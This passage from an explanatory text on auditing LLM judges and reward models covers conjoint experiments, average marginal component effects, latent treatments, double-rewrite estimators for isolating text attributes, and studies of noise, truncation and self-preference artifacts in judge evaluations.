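Answers with headings win 55% of the time with both judges (the marginal mean), but the AMCE of headings is three times as large for the first judge as for the second. The AMCEs differ because they compare headings with plain text, the baseline, and the judges differ on plain text. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of public preferences on AI regulation, reports marginal means as its main result for this reason, following advice from the political scientists Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley on comparing subgroups.

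### Three assumptions, when the respondent is a model

Hainmueller and colleagues rely on three assumptions to estimate the AMCE from observed choices, and a language model meets some of them better than a person does.

Conjoint analysis assumes that a respondent's choice depends only on the attributes shown, not on earlier pairs or on when the pair appears. People may use one pair as a reference point for the next, which researchers can check by comparing first answers with later ones. An auditor can prevent earlier pairs from influencing a model by opening a new conversation for every comparison. Putting ten comparisons into one prompt would reintroduce the problem, and choices would also depend on timing if the provider updated the judge halfway through. The assumption also implies that two prompts with the same attributes get the same choice. Models can do much worse than people on this,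 as the flight experiments below show.

Swapping the two profiles must not change the choice either. Reward models meet this condition automatically because they score each answer separately, but LLM judges often don't. Showing each pair in both orders stops a preference for the first answer from helping either profile, but the preference can still pull the AMCEs towards zero. For example, if a judge picks whichever answer comes first in a fifth of the pairs, those pairs become ties, which shrink the estimates.

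Finally, the experimenter must assign the attributes at random and give every combination under study some chance of appearing. Some combinations make no sense, such as a one-sentence answer with four headings. Hainmueller and colleagues had the same problem in a second experiment, on immigrants, and required doctors and research scientists to have at least two years of college. The AMCE comparing two occupations then averages only over the levels of education that both can have. An auditor also has to rewrite prose to set an attribute, whereas a survey designer only fills in a line of a table.

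### A conjoint audit of a judge

Suppose an auditor wants to know which features of answers to factual questions affect an LLM judge's verdicts, and picks six attributes with two levels each, which gives 64 combinations. For each of 500 prompts, the auditor draws four combinations at random, writes an answer for each, and groups the answers into two pairs. The auditor then shows the judge each pair in both orders, using a new conversation each time. This audit needs 2,000 answers and 2,000 verdicts, whereas the full design would need 32,000 answers.

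For each pair, y is 1 if answer A wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and ½ if the verdict changes with the order. For each attribute, d is +1 if only A has the second level, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if the answers match. The regression is

y − ½ = β₁d₁ + … + β₆d₆ + error

and each β estimates an AMCE. Surveys adjust their standard errors for the fact that one person gives several answers. Here there is only one respondent, so the auditor groups the errors by prompt instead. The invented results below have 95% intervals of about 0.04 either way.

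| Attribute | Change | AMCE | Win rate when the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Wrong to correct | 0.22 | 72% |
| Length | Short to long | 0.09 | 59% |
| Citation | None to one | 0.07 | 57% |
| Format | Plain to markdown | 0.05 | 55% |
| Tone | Tentative to confident | 0.03 | 53% |
| Opening | Direct to praising the question | −0.02 | 48% |

Correctness has the largest effect by a wide margin. Length, citations and markdown also help, while the intervals for tone and praise include zero. Suppose also that the judge picked the first answer in 58% of verdicts, and that swapping the order changed the winner in 20% of pairs. Those pairs count as half a win in the 72% for correctness, so part of the gap between 72% and 100% comes from the order of the answers rather than from the judge's willingness to accept errors.

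The AMCEs for length, citation and markdown add up to 0.21, but this can't establish that a long, formatted, referenced wrong answer roughly ties with a bare correct one, for the reason given with the tie-breaking judge. There is also little direct evidence, because only about 1 pair in 128, or 8 in 1,000, sets a wrong answer with all three features against a correct answer with none. An auditor who cares about that comparison should write more such pairs, or fit part-worths and check their predictions.

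The same data can be used to estimate interactions between attributes. If a citation has an effect of 0.11 on wrong answers and 0.03 on correct ones, the interaction is −0.08. Its interval is about twice as wide as those in the table, so this audit would only just distinguish it from zero. Six attributes form 15 pairs, and the auditor should decide beforehand which matter.

### Language models as choosers

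The largest conjoint studies of language models concern choices other than the quality of an answer. In the Moral Machine experiment, a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident and the respondent decides who is spared. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put such dilemmas to 52 models, with 5,000 to 50,000 scenarios each. They varied nine attributes and compared the models' AMCEs with those of the people in the original experiment. These are approximate values for the GPT-4 versions of 2023 and early 2024:

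| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| The larger group | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| People obeying the law | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit people over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 |

These AMCEs can exceed 0.50 because the scenarios compare one level directly with the other, with humans on one side and pets on the other. If people spare the humans a fraction q of the time, the AMCE is 2q − 1, so an AMCE of 0.6 means that they spared the humans 80% of the time.

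bin Ahmad and Takemoto describe the larger values as an excessive emphasis on certain principles. That may be partly an artefact of comparing one respondent with a crowd. If 80% of people always spared the humans and 20% always spared the pets, their AMCE would be 0.6 although nobody held a moderate view, and a model that always sided with the majority would get 1.0. The differences in direction, as with fitness, don't have this explanation. Nor do the reversals between versions of one product. Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers at first (−0.7) and pedestrians in its 002 version (0.7), and GPT-3.5's preference for the law-abiding fell from 0.7 in the version of March 2023 to about zero in later ones. Results for one version of a judge may not hold for the next.

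*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares how language models and people judge short stories. It uses 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers, 144 about causes and 62 about moral permissibility, with 25 yes-or-no answers from people to each. In one story, a merry-go-round horse that can hold one child breaks when Billy, who is not allowed on, joins Suzy. People tend to say that Billy caused it, because he broke a rule. GPT-4 matched the human verdict (yes, no or ambiguous) on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones. These agreement rates don't show which factors a model weighs differently from people, so Nie and colleagues also estimated an AMCE for each factor, such as whether someone broke a norm or whether a death was inevitable. Models weighed the factors quite differently from people. These AMCEs are weaker evidence of causal effects than those in the Moral Machine,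 because no one randomised the factors across the whole collection. Each original paper had manipulated one or a few of them, and two experts labelled which factors each story contained, so a factor may coincide with other features of the stories.

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) reports the flight experiments, and its current version tests four models with public weights. In one question, the model chooses between flight A, which costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B, which costs $350 and takes two. Inserting four invisible characters after the question raised one model's probability of choosing A from 0.438 to 0.531. Adding five blank lines lowered another model's probability of choosing A from 0.915 to 0.593. Repeating the original question would not reveal this sensitivity, because the probabilities change only when the text changes.

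Mohammadi then compared ten harmless edits, such as "Option" for "Flight" or a semicolon for a comma, with a $150 change in the price of A. Because a program can apply the edits, Mohammadi could run the fully crossed design, with all 1,024 combinations of edits at each price. Shapley values divided the combined effect among the changes. For two of the models, the ten edits together accounted for more of the effect than the price on half of the 16 flight questions, while for the other two, the price accounted for more on three quarters of them. The wording also interacted with the price. Raising the price lowered one model's log-odds of choosing A by 3.25 under the original wording and by 2.50 with all ten edits.

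The effect of a cue can even change direction when the prompt is worded differently. Under the original wording, adding "only $200" made the same model more likely to choose the cheap flight. Across all 1,024 wordings, it raised the probability of that choice in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. A researcher who tested only one wording could have reported either an increase or a decrease.

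Mohammadi's most striking figure is less secure because it depends heavily on how finely the text is divided. When Shapley values divided the credit for a model's answer among the 49 pieces of the flight question, the two prices and two travel times received only 11.2%. Those four pieces would get 8.2% if every piece counted equally. For another model, their median share rose from 19.1% to 64.7% when all the other words counted as a single piece. All four models also responded to the flights' attributes, choosing a flight with a probability above 0.9 whenever it was better on one attribute and no worse on the other.

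For an audit, the edit results matter more than the share. An AMCE estimated with a single judge prompt is the effect under that prompt, and it may differ under another. Vaugrante and Hagendorff similarly warn that, because of judge design, two studies can reach different conclusions about the same facts. Auditors can address this by writing several equivalent judge prompts and assigning one at random to each pair, which makes the wording another attribute of the conjoint.

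### From choosers to scorers

The Moral Machine, *MoCa* and the flight experiments test what a model would choose or whom it would blame. None of them tests a model that scores answers, so it would be a mistake to apply their coefficients to reward models or LLM judges. A model that favours the cheap flight when choosing for itself may not favour it when grading travel advice.

The attributes also change from facts stated in the prompt, such as a price, to properties of the whole answer, such as its tone or completeness. Some of these properties ought to affect the score. With a reward model, the auditor doesn't need pairs and can instead draw answers at random, score each one, and compare average scores within prompts. This gives an average marginal component effect (AMCE) in units of reward.

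*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) used models in place of the human respondents in six published conjoint studies. The models sometimes recovered the direction of an effect, but they did poorly on its size and on differences between subgroups, and their results varied from one model to another. These are serious failings in a substitute for survey respondents, but they are not an objection to a conjoint audit of a judge, which studies the model's own preferences.

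*JudgeProfile* (2026) fits a profile of how much a judge weighs each of 87 attributes, including readability, humour, politeness and verbosity. A fitted profile can cover far more attributes than a conjoint, because no auditor could rewrite answers along 87 dimensions. However, its weights describe causes only to the extent that the attributes vary independently in the answers. Ordinary answers don't guarantee this independence, as randomisation would.

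### Does a positive AMCE mean that most prefer the attribute?

Political scientists often summarise a positive AMCE by saying that voters prefer the attribute. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that this can be false even when every respondent is rational. The AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, so its sign can be the opposite of the majority's preference.

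A small example shows how. Three people compare answers that vary in citation, format and length. The first cares about citations above all and wants one. The other two decide by format, then by length, and only if both are equal do they look at citations, which they mildly dislike. For the first person, the AMCE of a citation is 0.50. For each of the others, the citation decides only a quarter of the pairs, those that tie on format and length, and it loses all of them when the two answers differ on it. Their win rate for citations is therefore ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ½ = 0.375, and their AMCE is −0.125. The average over the three people is

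(0.50 − 0.125 − 0.125) / 3 ≈ 0.083

A citation raises the chance of winning, although two of the three would rather not have one.

The inventors of the AMCE accept the arithmetic but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. They argue that candidates in an election differ in many ways at once, so whether a preference affects a vote depends on how strong it is. For example, most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate, all else equal. An overwhelming majority would then share a preference that has almost no effect on any result, and the AMCE would correctly be close to zero. They prove that the AMCE equals the attribute's average effect on a candidate's expected vote share, whatever the structure of the voters' preferences, as long as the experiment's voters and candidates match the election's. They agree that the AMCE is neither the fraction of voters who prefer the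 attribute nor the attribute's effect on the chance of winning a majority.

I think the reply is right about vote shares, and the criticism right about how people often describe the results. 

With a single judge, prompts take the place of voters. A positive AMCE for citations could come from a strong preference for them on a few medical questions and a slight preference against them on all the others. The AMCE is still useful for auditing a leaderboard, because a win rate is like a vote share. But to find out whether the judge favours citations on most prompts, an auditor has to count the prompts where it does. Conjoint surveys can't supply the equivalent count of voters, since each person answers only a handful of questions. An auditor can get the count for a judge by having it compare, for every prompt and in both orders, two answers that differ only in the citation.

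## Changing one attribute of a text and nothing else

A survey designer can change one line of a table and leave the others alone, but the attributes of prose are harder to separate. Making an answer longer usually adds content. Making it more confident means removing hedges, which changes what it claims. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), a study of how LLM judges check rewritten text, includes the sentence "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". Replacing "often" with "always" makes the sentence sound surer, but it also makes a plausible claim false. If a judge then lowers its rating, the cause could be the tone or the falsehood.

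An edit like this is a bundled treatment: it changes both the attribute under study and something else that can affect the score. The two changes are aliased within the text, so crossing the factors doesn't separate their effects. Even if an auditor balances length perfectly against correctness and markdown, every increase in length still adds content.

### Latent treatments

Political scientists have the same difficulty when they test the effect of a speech or an advertisement. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call an attribute a latent treatment if a researcher can change it only by changing the text. Let Z be 1 if a text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let B stand for everything else in the text that affects the response. The researcher has a rule for coding Z but doesn't know what B contains. The effect of interest is

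ATE = Σ_b [E(Y(1, b)) − E(Y(0, b))] × P(B = b)

where Y(z, b) is the response to a text with Z = z and B = b. The obvious estimate is the average response to texts with the attribute minus the average response to texts without it. It is reliable if B is unrelated to Z, or if B doesn't affect the response. Assigning texts to readers at random guarantees neither, because it randomises who reads each text and leaves the contents of the texts as they were.

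Fong and Grimmer illustrate this with invented figures for campaign advertisements and turnout. Z is whether an advertisement attacks the opponent, and B is whether it focuses on policy.

| Advertisement | Share of advertisements | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no policy | 20% | 40% |
| No attack, policy | 40% | 50% |
| Attack, no policy | 30% | 35% |
| Attack, policy | 10% | 39% |

An attack lowers turnout by 5 points in advertisements that don't focus on policy and by 11 points in those that do. Half of the advertisements focus on policy, so the average effect is −8 points. Turnout is 36.0% with an attack and 46.7% without one, a difference of −10.7 points. This overstates the effect because attack advertisements focus on policy less often than the others, and policy raises turnout.

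Fong and Grimmer judged that two thirds of 29 survey experiments in two leading journals might have confounded the intended treatment with another one. They also found that 97% of the experiments used a single text for each condition. This is a problem even when an edit changes only the intended attribute, because the effect may depend on the rest of the text.

Their remedy is to write many versions. In an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, they wrote 100 wordings of a statement about US legal commitments and combined them at random with other arguments. The statement raised support by 5.2 points out of 100 in the first run and 2.7 in the second. A critic could object that texts with this statement mentioned dates more often, and that the dates raised support. Because only some versions mentioned dates, the researchers could adjust for them afterwards, which changed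 the estimates to 4.7 and 2.5. An auditor studying confidence could likewise make some answers confident by cutting hedges, others by using stronger verbs and others by adding "clearly". If somebody later suspects that cutting hedges caused the effect, the auditor can test this with the existing scores.

### Information equivalence

An edit that changes only one thing on the page can still change several things in a reader's mind. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support using force against a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers wanted the effect of democracy alone, which requires that the two descriptions leave beliefs about everything else the same:

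B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) for every respondent i

Here B_i stands for respondent i's beliefs about the background, such as the country's wealth or location. This condition is called information equivalence. To test it, Dafoe and colleagues asked about ten background features, and the two groups differed on all ten. Respondents who read "democracy" were more likely to assume that the country was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. Questions like these are called placebo tests because they look for an effect where there should be none.

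Adding detail only partly helped. When the text specified alliances and trade, the groups differed less on those features and closely related ones, but still differed on religion and region. A story in which chance decided the outcome worked better. In one version, the president of a fragile democracy survived a shooting. In the other, the president died and the army took power. Readers could therefore infer little about the country's past from its type of government.

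If adding a citation raises a judge's rating, the judge may be rewarding citations as such, or it may be treating them as a sign that the answer is accurate. An auditor can run a placebo test by asking the judge to rate only the accuracy of each version, in separate conversations. If the version with the citation gets a higher accuracy rating even though both make the same claims, information equivalence fails. A reward model can't be prompted to rate accuracy separately, so the best available substitute is to vary citations and actual correctness independently.

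How much a failure of information equivalence matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A developer who wants to know how much adding citations would raise a language model's scores needs only the total effect of adding them. Information equivalence is necessary when the auditor wants to attribute that effect to a preference for citations themselves.

### Can helpfulness vary on its own?

*RATE* defines the effect of an attribute by comparing two hypothetical answers that are identical in every other respect. If the attribute is helpfulness, the two must share a topic, a writing style and a sentiment. But an answer is helpful because it is relevant, correct, clear and complete. If all of those also stay fixed, neither answer can be more helpful than the other.

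In practice, the auditor's instructions determine what changes. *RATE* compares telling a language model to make an answer more helpful with telling it to do so by providing "additional relevant information or clarification". The second instruction is clearer, but an audit that uses it measures a different attribute, closer to completeness.

Researchers disagree about what to estimate in such cases. *Text-Transport* (2023) argues for the natural effect, which includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies the attribute. It gives the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so an effect of optimism without the emotion would be hard to interpret. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) estimates the effect of the attribute alone, averaged over all possible variations of the rest of the text, and notes that the quality of the estimate depends on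 how well the rest is described. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) defines the effect by a hypothetical intervention in which the writer is told to write differently.

For helpfulness, the easiest intervention to defend is varying the instruction given to the writer. An auditor can randomise the instruction exactly and then report the effect of asking a particular language model for a more helpful answer, though the result may not hold for another rewriter. The auditor also has to decide whether extra length is part of becoming more helpful. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for features that follow from the treatment, since that removes part of the effect.

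One component of helpfulness, relevance, can vary while every word of the answer stays the same, because it also depends on the question. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use this in training. They attach existing pairs of answers to an unrelated question and teach the reward model to treat the two as tied. An auditor could use the same idea as a crossed test, with a recipe and a history essay as answers to both a cooking question and a history question:

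I = [r(recipe, cooking) − r(essay, cooking)] − [r(recipe, history) − r(essay, history)]

Each prompt's arbitrary constant cancels out, and so does any fixed preference for one text's wording, length or tone. Only the reward for matching the answer to the question remains.

### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

Language models asked to change one attribute of a text may also change others. Srivastava and colleagues call ideal counterfactuals of a text intractable and use LLM rewrites as approximations. *RATE* tries to correct the errors that such rewrites introduce.

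Let w_i be 1 if answer y_i has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and let R be the reward. Re(y, w) is the language model's rewrite of y, with the attribute set to w. The prompt stays the same throughout. The naive estimator involves no rewriting:

naive = average of R(y_i) where w_i = 1, minus average of R(y_i) where w_i = 0

This is the comparison that could not tell the invented scorers P and Q apart. The single-rewrite estimator compares each answer with its own rewrite and averages the differences:

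- if w_i = 1: R(y_i) − R(Re(y_i, 0))
- if w_i = 0: R(Re(y_i, 1)) − R(y_i)

The double-rewrite estimator replaces the original with a second rewrite, which changes the attribute back:

- if w_i = 1: R(Re(Re(y_i, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y_i, 0))
- if w_i = 0: R(Re(y_i, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y_i, 1), 0))

Both texts in the comparison have now passed through the rewriter. If the rewriter always tidies what it touches, both are tidy.

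To test this, the researchers chose an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that did begin with one. Then GPT-4o rewrote the reviews, with an instruction to change the first letter and nothing else. These are two of the reviews:

| Start of the original review | Original | Rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite difference | Double-rewrite difference |
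|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It wsa great to see" | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| "My girlfriend once brought" | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

In the first review, GPT-4o dropped the opening words and corrected the spelling. The reward rose by 2 points, and in the single-rewrite estimator this increase is counted as an effect of the missing vowel. The second rewrite restored "It was" but not the typos, so the double-rewrite difference is zero. In the second review, "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" and then "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites say "ex-girlfriend", so the change from "girlfriend" hardly affects the comparison between them.

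### What the correction assumes

*RATE* proves that the double-rewrite estimator is unbiased under two assumptions. Describe an answer by W, the attribute; Z, the features that rewriting never alters, such as the topic; and ξ, the features that it may alter, such as spelling. The assumptions are:

1. After a rewrite, ξ follows the same distribution whichever way the attribute changed.
2. The reward is a sum, R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ).

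For an answer that started with the attribute, write ξ′ for the altered features after the first rewrite and ξ″ for those after the second. The difference is then

[R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z)] + [R₂(ξ″) − R₂(ξ′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the attribute. The second averages to zero, because ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution.

The first assumption fails when the unwanted change depends on the direction of the rewrite. A model may add examples when it lengthens an answer, then remove them when it shortens the answer again. The estimated effect of length then includes the value of the examples. Rewriting twice therefore cancels out changes the rewriter makes in both directions, such as correcting spelling, but it can't separate length from content.

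The second assumption, additivity, rules out any interaction between the attribute and the rewriting errors. Suppose an attribute adds 0.6 to the score of a clean answer but only 0.2 to one with typos, and half of the original answers have typos. The average effect is 0.4. If the rewriter removes every typo, the double-rewrite estimator returns 0.6. When only additivity fails, the estimator still measures the effect of the attribute in text as the rewriter leaves it. That may be close enough if the answers of interest are already clean and fluent, but not if they come from people typing quickly.

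Additivity is not a safe default, as the interaction between comments and correctness in the code audit showed. An auditor can check for such interactions with a small crossed experiment. The two rewrites of each answer already supply a clean version with the attribute and a clean version without it. A script copies both and inserts typos at the same rate, which makes four cells:

I = [r(with, typos) − r(without, typos)] − [r(with, clean) − r(without, clean)]

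In the example, I = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. An estimate near zero with a narrow interval would support additivity for typos. The auditor would have to repeat the check for other things the rewriter tends to alter, such as formatting, and can't check changes nobody has noticed.

### What the experiments found

In the vowel experiment, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier instead of a reward model, because the length of a review should barely affect whether it is classified as positive. They drew samples of 9,374 film reviews in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate of the effect of length followed this correlation closely. The single-rewrite estimate started near zero and drifted downwards, while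 the double-rewrite estimate didn't change.

Both tests had an expected effect of zero. They are good evidence that the double-rewrite estimator doesn't produce a spurious effect from a correlation, but they can't show whether it measures the size of a real effect accurately. A planted effect of known size would test that.

The researchers then applied the method to several reward models that had scored well on the RewardBench benchmark. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. *RATE* suggests that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of naive comparisons. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was developed to reduce several biases in another, FsfairX. Its length bias improved less by the double-rewrite estimate than by the naive one, and it may have acquired a penalty for complexity.

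A smaller estimate for length is expected if long answers are often better. But GPT-4o may also lengthen answers differently from other writers, and nobody knows the true effect here. Some reward models of the same period strongly preferred elaborate answers on RM-Bench, so the claim about artefacts shouldn't be extended to reward models in general.

### Rules, templates and rewriting models

Auditors can also avoid free rewriting, at the price of studying fewer attributes.

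| Method | Typical change | Precision | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applied by a script | Comments in code, blank lines, a different number | Exact, and a program can confirm it | Mostly surface features and simple errors |
| Template with slots | A name, or a sentence from a fixed list | Exact within the slot | Many combinations of one kind of text |
| LLM rewrite | Tone, sentiment, complexity | Uncertain, with unrequested changes | Almost any attribute that words can describe |

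The comment-only edits in the code audit are an example of the first method. But precise edits aren't always harmless, as the blank lines in the flight experiments showed.

A result from a template may depend on the template's fixed parts, even when the template can produce many different texts. Fong and Grimmer could assemble 555,660 different texts from their lists of statements, but all of them were short arguments about Hong Kong.

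*RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to make LLM rewrites more precise. A language model first quotes the passages that show the behaviour being studied, and the rewriter starts its edits from those passages. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The rewriter is instructed to preserve the length, the style and even the errors, and to edit beyond the quoted passages only where the answer would otherwise stop making sense. This should reduce unrequested changes, but the rewriter may not follow the instructions.

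### Spelling noise and reports of bias

In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that an edit that also fixes spelling can change some judges' decisions through that side effect. They used 3,822 responses to questions that the context doesn't answer, such as which of two employees "lacked the stamina". LLM judges had to decide whether each response pointed to one person, to the other, or to neither. A script then added noise to the responses, and the judges decided again. The table shows how many decisions changed at a noise setting of 0.3, which for typos means altering about three words in ten.

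| Judge | Punctuation and capitals | Typos | Typos, informal spelling and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

Judges switched from "neither" to a named person much more often than the reverse, up to 120 times as often at realistic noise levels. Unequal starting points can't explain this, because each judge started with "neither" in about half the cases. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole context to recognise a neutral response, while a single surviving fragment can suggest that the response takes a side. The imbalance was significant in three of the four judges and weaker in the more robust ones.

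GPT-5.4's rates hardly vary with the type of noise, and some of its changes may be random. The other three judges always gave their most likely answer, so the edits must have caused their changes.

Ryu and colleagues counted any move from "neither" to a name as bias, without checking whether the name fitted the stereotype. They also didn't verify that each noisy response kept its meaning, and one of the fillers in the informal condition was "idk" ("I don't know"). That filler should push a judge towards "neither", so it probably works against the main result.

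An auditor who used Llama-3.1-8B to compare hastily typed originals with LLM rewrites could conclude that the rewrites were less biased even if the rewriter had only corrected the spelling.

### Truncated answers and a 32-point effect

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a more basic failure. Judges had to tell factual answers from false ones written by a language model, with the two presented in pairs. The selection accuracy of one judge, GLM, was 0.96 on an English benchmark but only 0.64 on Turkish items. The gap first appeared with 50 items and remained with 500, when the 95% interval for the Turkish figure was 0.60 to 0.68.

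Ballı found several plausible explanations, including a lack of Turkish in GLM's training data. A controlled experiment then seemed to trace the cause to an interaction between writer and judge. GLM scored 0.61 when DeepSeek had written the Turkish answers and 1.00 when Gemini had.

All of this was an artifact of a length limit. A single setting capped both the judges' verdicts and DeepSeek's answers at five tokens, which was enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B" but cut the answers off after about two words. When Ballı finally read the DeepSeek items, 81.0% began with a fragment of small talk such as "Of course", 12.2% repeated the factual answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. With a separate limit for the answers, the false ones averaged 20 words and GLM's selection accuracy rose to 1.00.

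More data made the estimate precise, and the controlled experiment correctly identified the writer as the source, but neither involved inspecting the answers. During the investigation, Ballı noticed that DeepSeek's answers averaged two words and Gemini's about 45, but made the difference part of the explanation instead of treating it as a warning.

In the same data, judges' preference for markdown differed between short and long answers. Ballı showed judges the same factual answer with and without a bullet point. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time for Turkish answers of one or two words and 81% of the time for answers of 16 words or more, while GLM's rate fell from 89% to 65%. The short and long answers came from different writers, so length may not be the cause. The two versions also always appeared in the same order, so these rates may partly reflect a preference for position.

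Ballı explains the failure through the test oracle problem in software engineering. A test oracle is a mechanical way to decide whether a program's output is correct. If a script makes a false answer by changing a number in a true one, comparing the two strings shows whether the change happened. In a demonstration with 50 sentences, the script was set to skip 20 of the changes, and the comparison caught all 20. A false answer written freely by a language model has no such test.

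This overstates how hard the original fault was to catch. A string comparison would have found the 12.2% of answers that were copies, and a word count would have flagged most of the others. The oracle problem is more serious when a fluent answer of normal length was meant to be false but is true, because no simple program can detect that.

### Checks before scoring

The cheapest protection is to read the items. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 from every combination of writer, language and prompt before calculating anything. If a fraction p of the items is faulty, the number needed for a 99% chance of seeing at least one is

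n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up, which gives 13 items when 30% are faulty, 21 when 20% are, and 44 when 10% are. Rare faults can easily escape. With a fault rate of 5%, somebody who reads 20 items will miss the problem 36% of the time. Ballı also recommends reporting the average length for each condition, the share of copies, and the share of fragments or conversational openings. These can cover every item, because a program can count them.

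Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, combine several controls in JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of 12 biases. They start from pairs of answers in which people preferred one. For most stylistic biases, such as those toward citations or an assertive tone, a language model removes the feature from the better answer and adds it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. They use only pairs in which the worse answer is at most twice as long as the better one, except when they study length itself. Without this limit, a judge biased toward long answers could appear to be biased toward citations. The limit still allows a large difference in length, and it applies before the rewriting, which can add more length. An auditor should also measure the length ratio after rewriting.

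A stronger model then judges each rewritten pair, and the benchmark keeps only those for which its preference agrees with the original human one. Of 500 pairs per bias, 397 survived for sentiment, 304 for attractive formatting and 291 for length. This filter should remove pairs in which the rewrite changed which answer is better, but it also removes others. For gender and race, the researchers only placed a sentence about identity in front of the better answer, which can't make its content less correct, but only 327 gender pairs and 297 race pairs survived. For each discarded pair, the filtering model must have disagreed with the human label or reacted to the added sentence. In the second case, the filter discards pairs that reveal the bias, so the benchmark may make judges similar to the filtering model look better than they are.

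LLM reviewers can also overlook a change that they would catch in isolation. *Same Change, Different Meaning* tested four of them on edits that altered a claim. They wrongly approved the alteration 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite than when it was the only change. In the example with "often" and "always", DeepSeek rejected the edit on its own but approved the rewrite, calling the change minor. A checklist reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points, although Gemma still approved 19 of 80 altered passages. Small edits are therefore easier to verify, and a reviewer needs specific questions about them. People can also compare the rewritten pairs, which helps determine whether an effect is a bias.

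Double rewriting provides another check without extra work. If the rewriter changed only the attribute, a second rewrite that changes it back should restore the original distribution of rewards. When *RATE* tried this by reversing sentiment in a public dataset of chatbot answers, the distribution shifted, which showed that the rewrites had changed something else too. Detecting this did not require anyone to specify what else had changed.

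After scoring, the auditor should count changed verdicts in both directions. JudgeBiasBench reports how many initially correct judgments become wrong after the edit. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this was 384 out of 3,777, or 10.2%. But 291 judgments went from wrong to correct, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Much of the 10.2% may reflect unstable verdicts on close pairs. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 judgments became wrong and 118 became correct, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%.

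## When a measured effect counts as a bias

Suppose an auditor turns 200 answers into numbered lists and a judge's ratings rise by 0.4 points on average. That is an effect. Calling it a bias takes an argument with three premises:

1. The edit changed only the attribute under study.
2. The attribute is irrelevant to quality, or the scorer gives it more weight than it deserves.
3. The standard of quality behind that judgement is sound.

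### Objections to each premise

Edits rarely change only one thing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates length with a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, so a scorer that prefers it may be responding to the extra information. But people can judge the same two texts. If they prefer the short version despite the extra information in the long one, the scorer's preference differs from theirs on that pair, whatever the edit changed. It remains uncertain whether the fault is a preference for length, detail or something else.

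The second premise is open to the objection that few attributes are irrelevant to quality. A list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a scorer that ignored lists would be a worse scorer. The auditor can reply by claiming only excess weight:

bias = effect on the scorer − effect the attribute deserves

The order of two answers should not affect a judge's verdict, so any effect of order is a bias. Lists can make an answer better, so the auditor needs some standard of quality to determine how large an effect they should have before calling the measured effect a bias.

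Every available standard has faults, but a standard can support a claim of bias if its faults are unrelated to the bias being tested. For example, unit tests with gaps can still show that a reward model overvalues comments, as long as the gaps have nothing to do with comments.

Research on judges that favour their own answers shows how much depends on the deserved effect. A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that stronger models favour themselves more, but that much of this preference is justified. The suspicious cases are those in which a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even these need a baseline, because a question that a judge answered wrongly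 is probably also hard for it to grade. They put another model's wrong answer in place of the judge's own:

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

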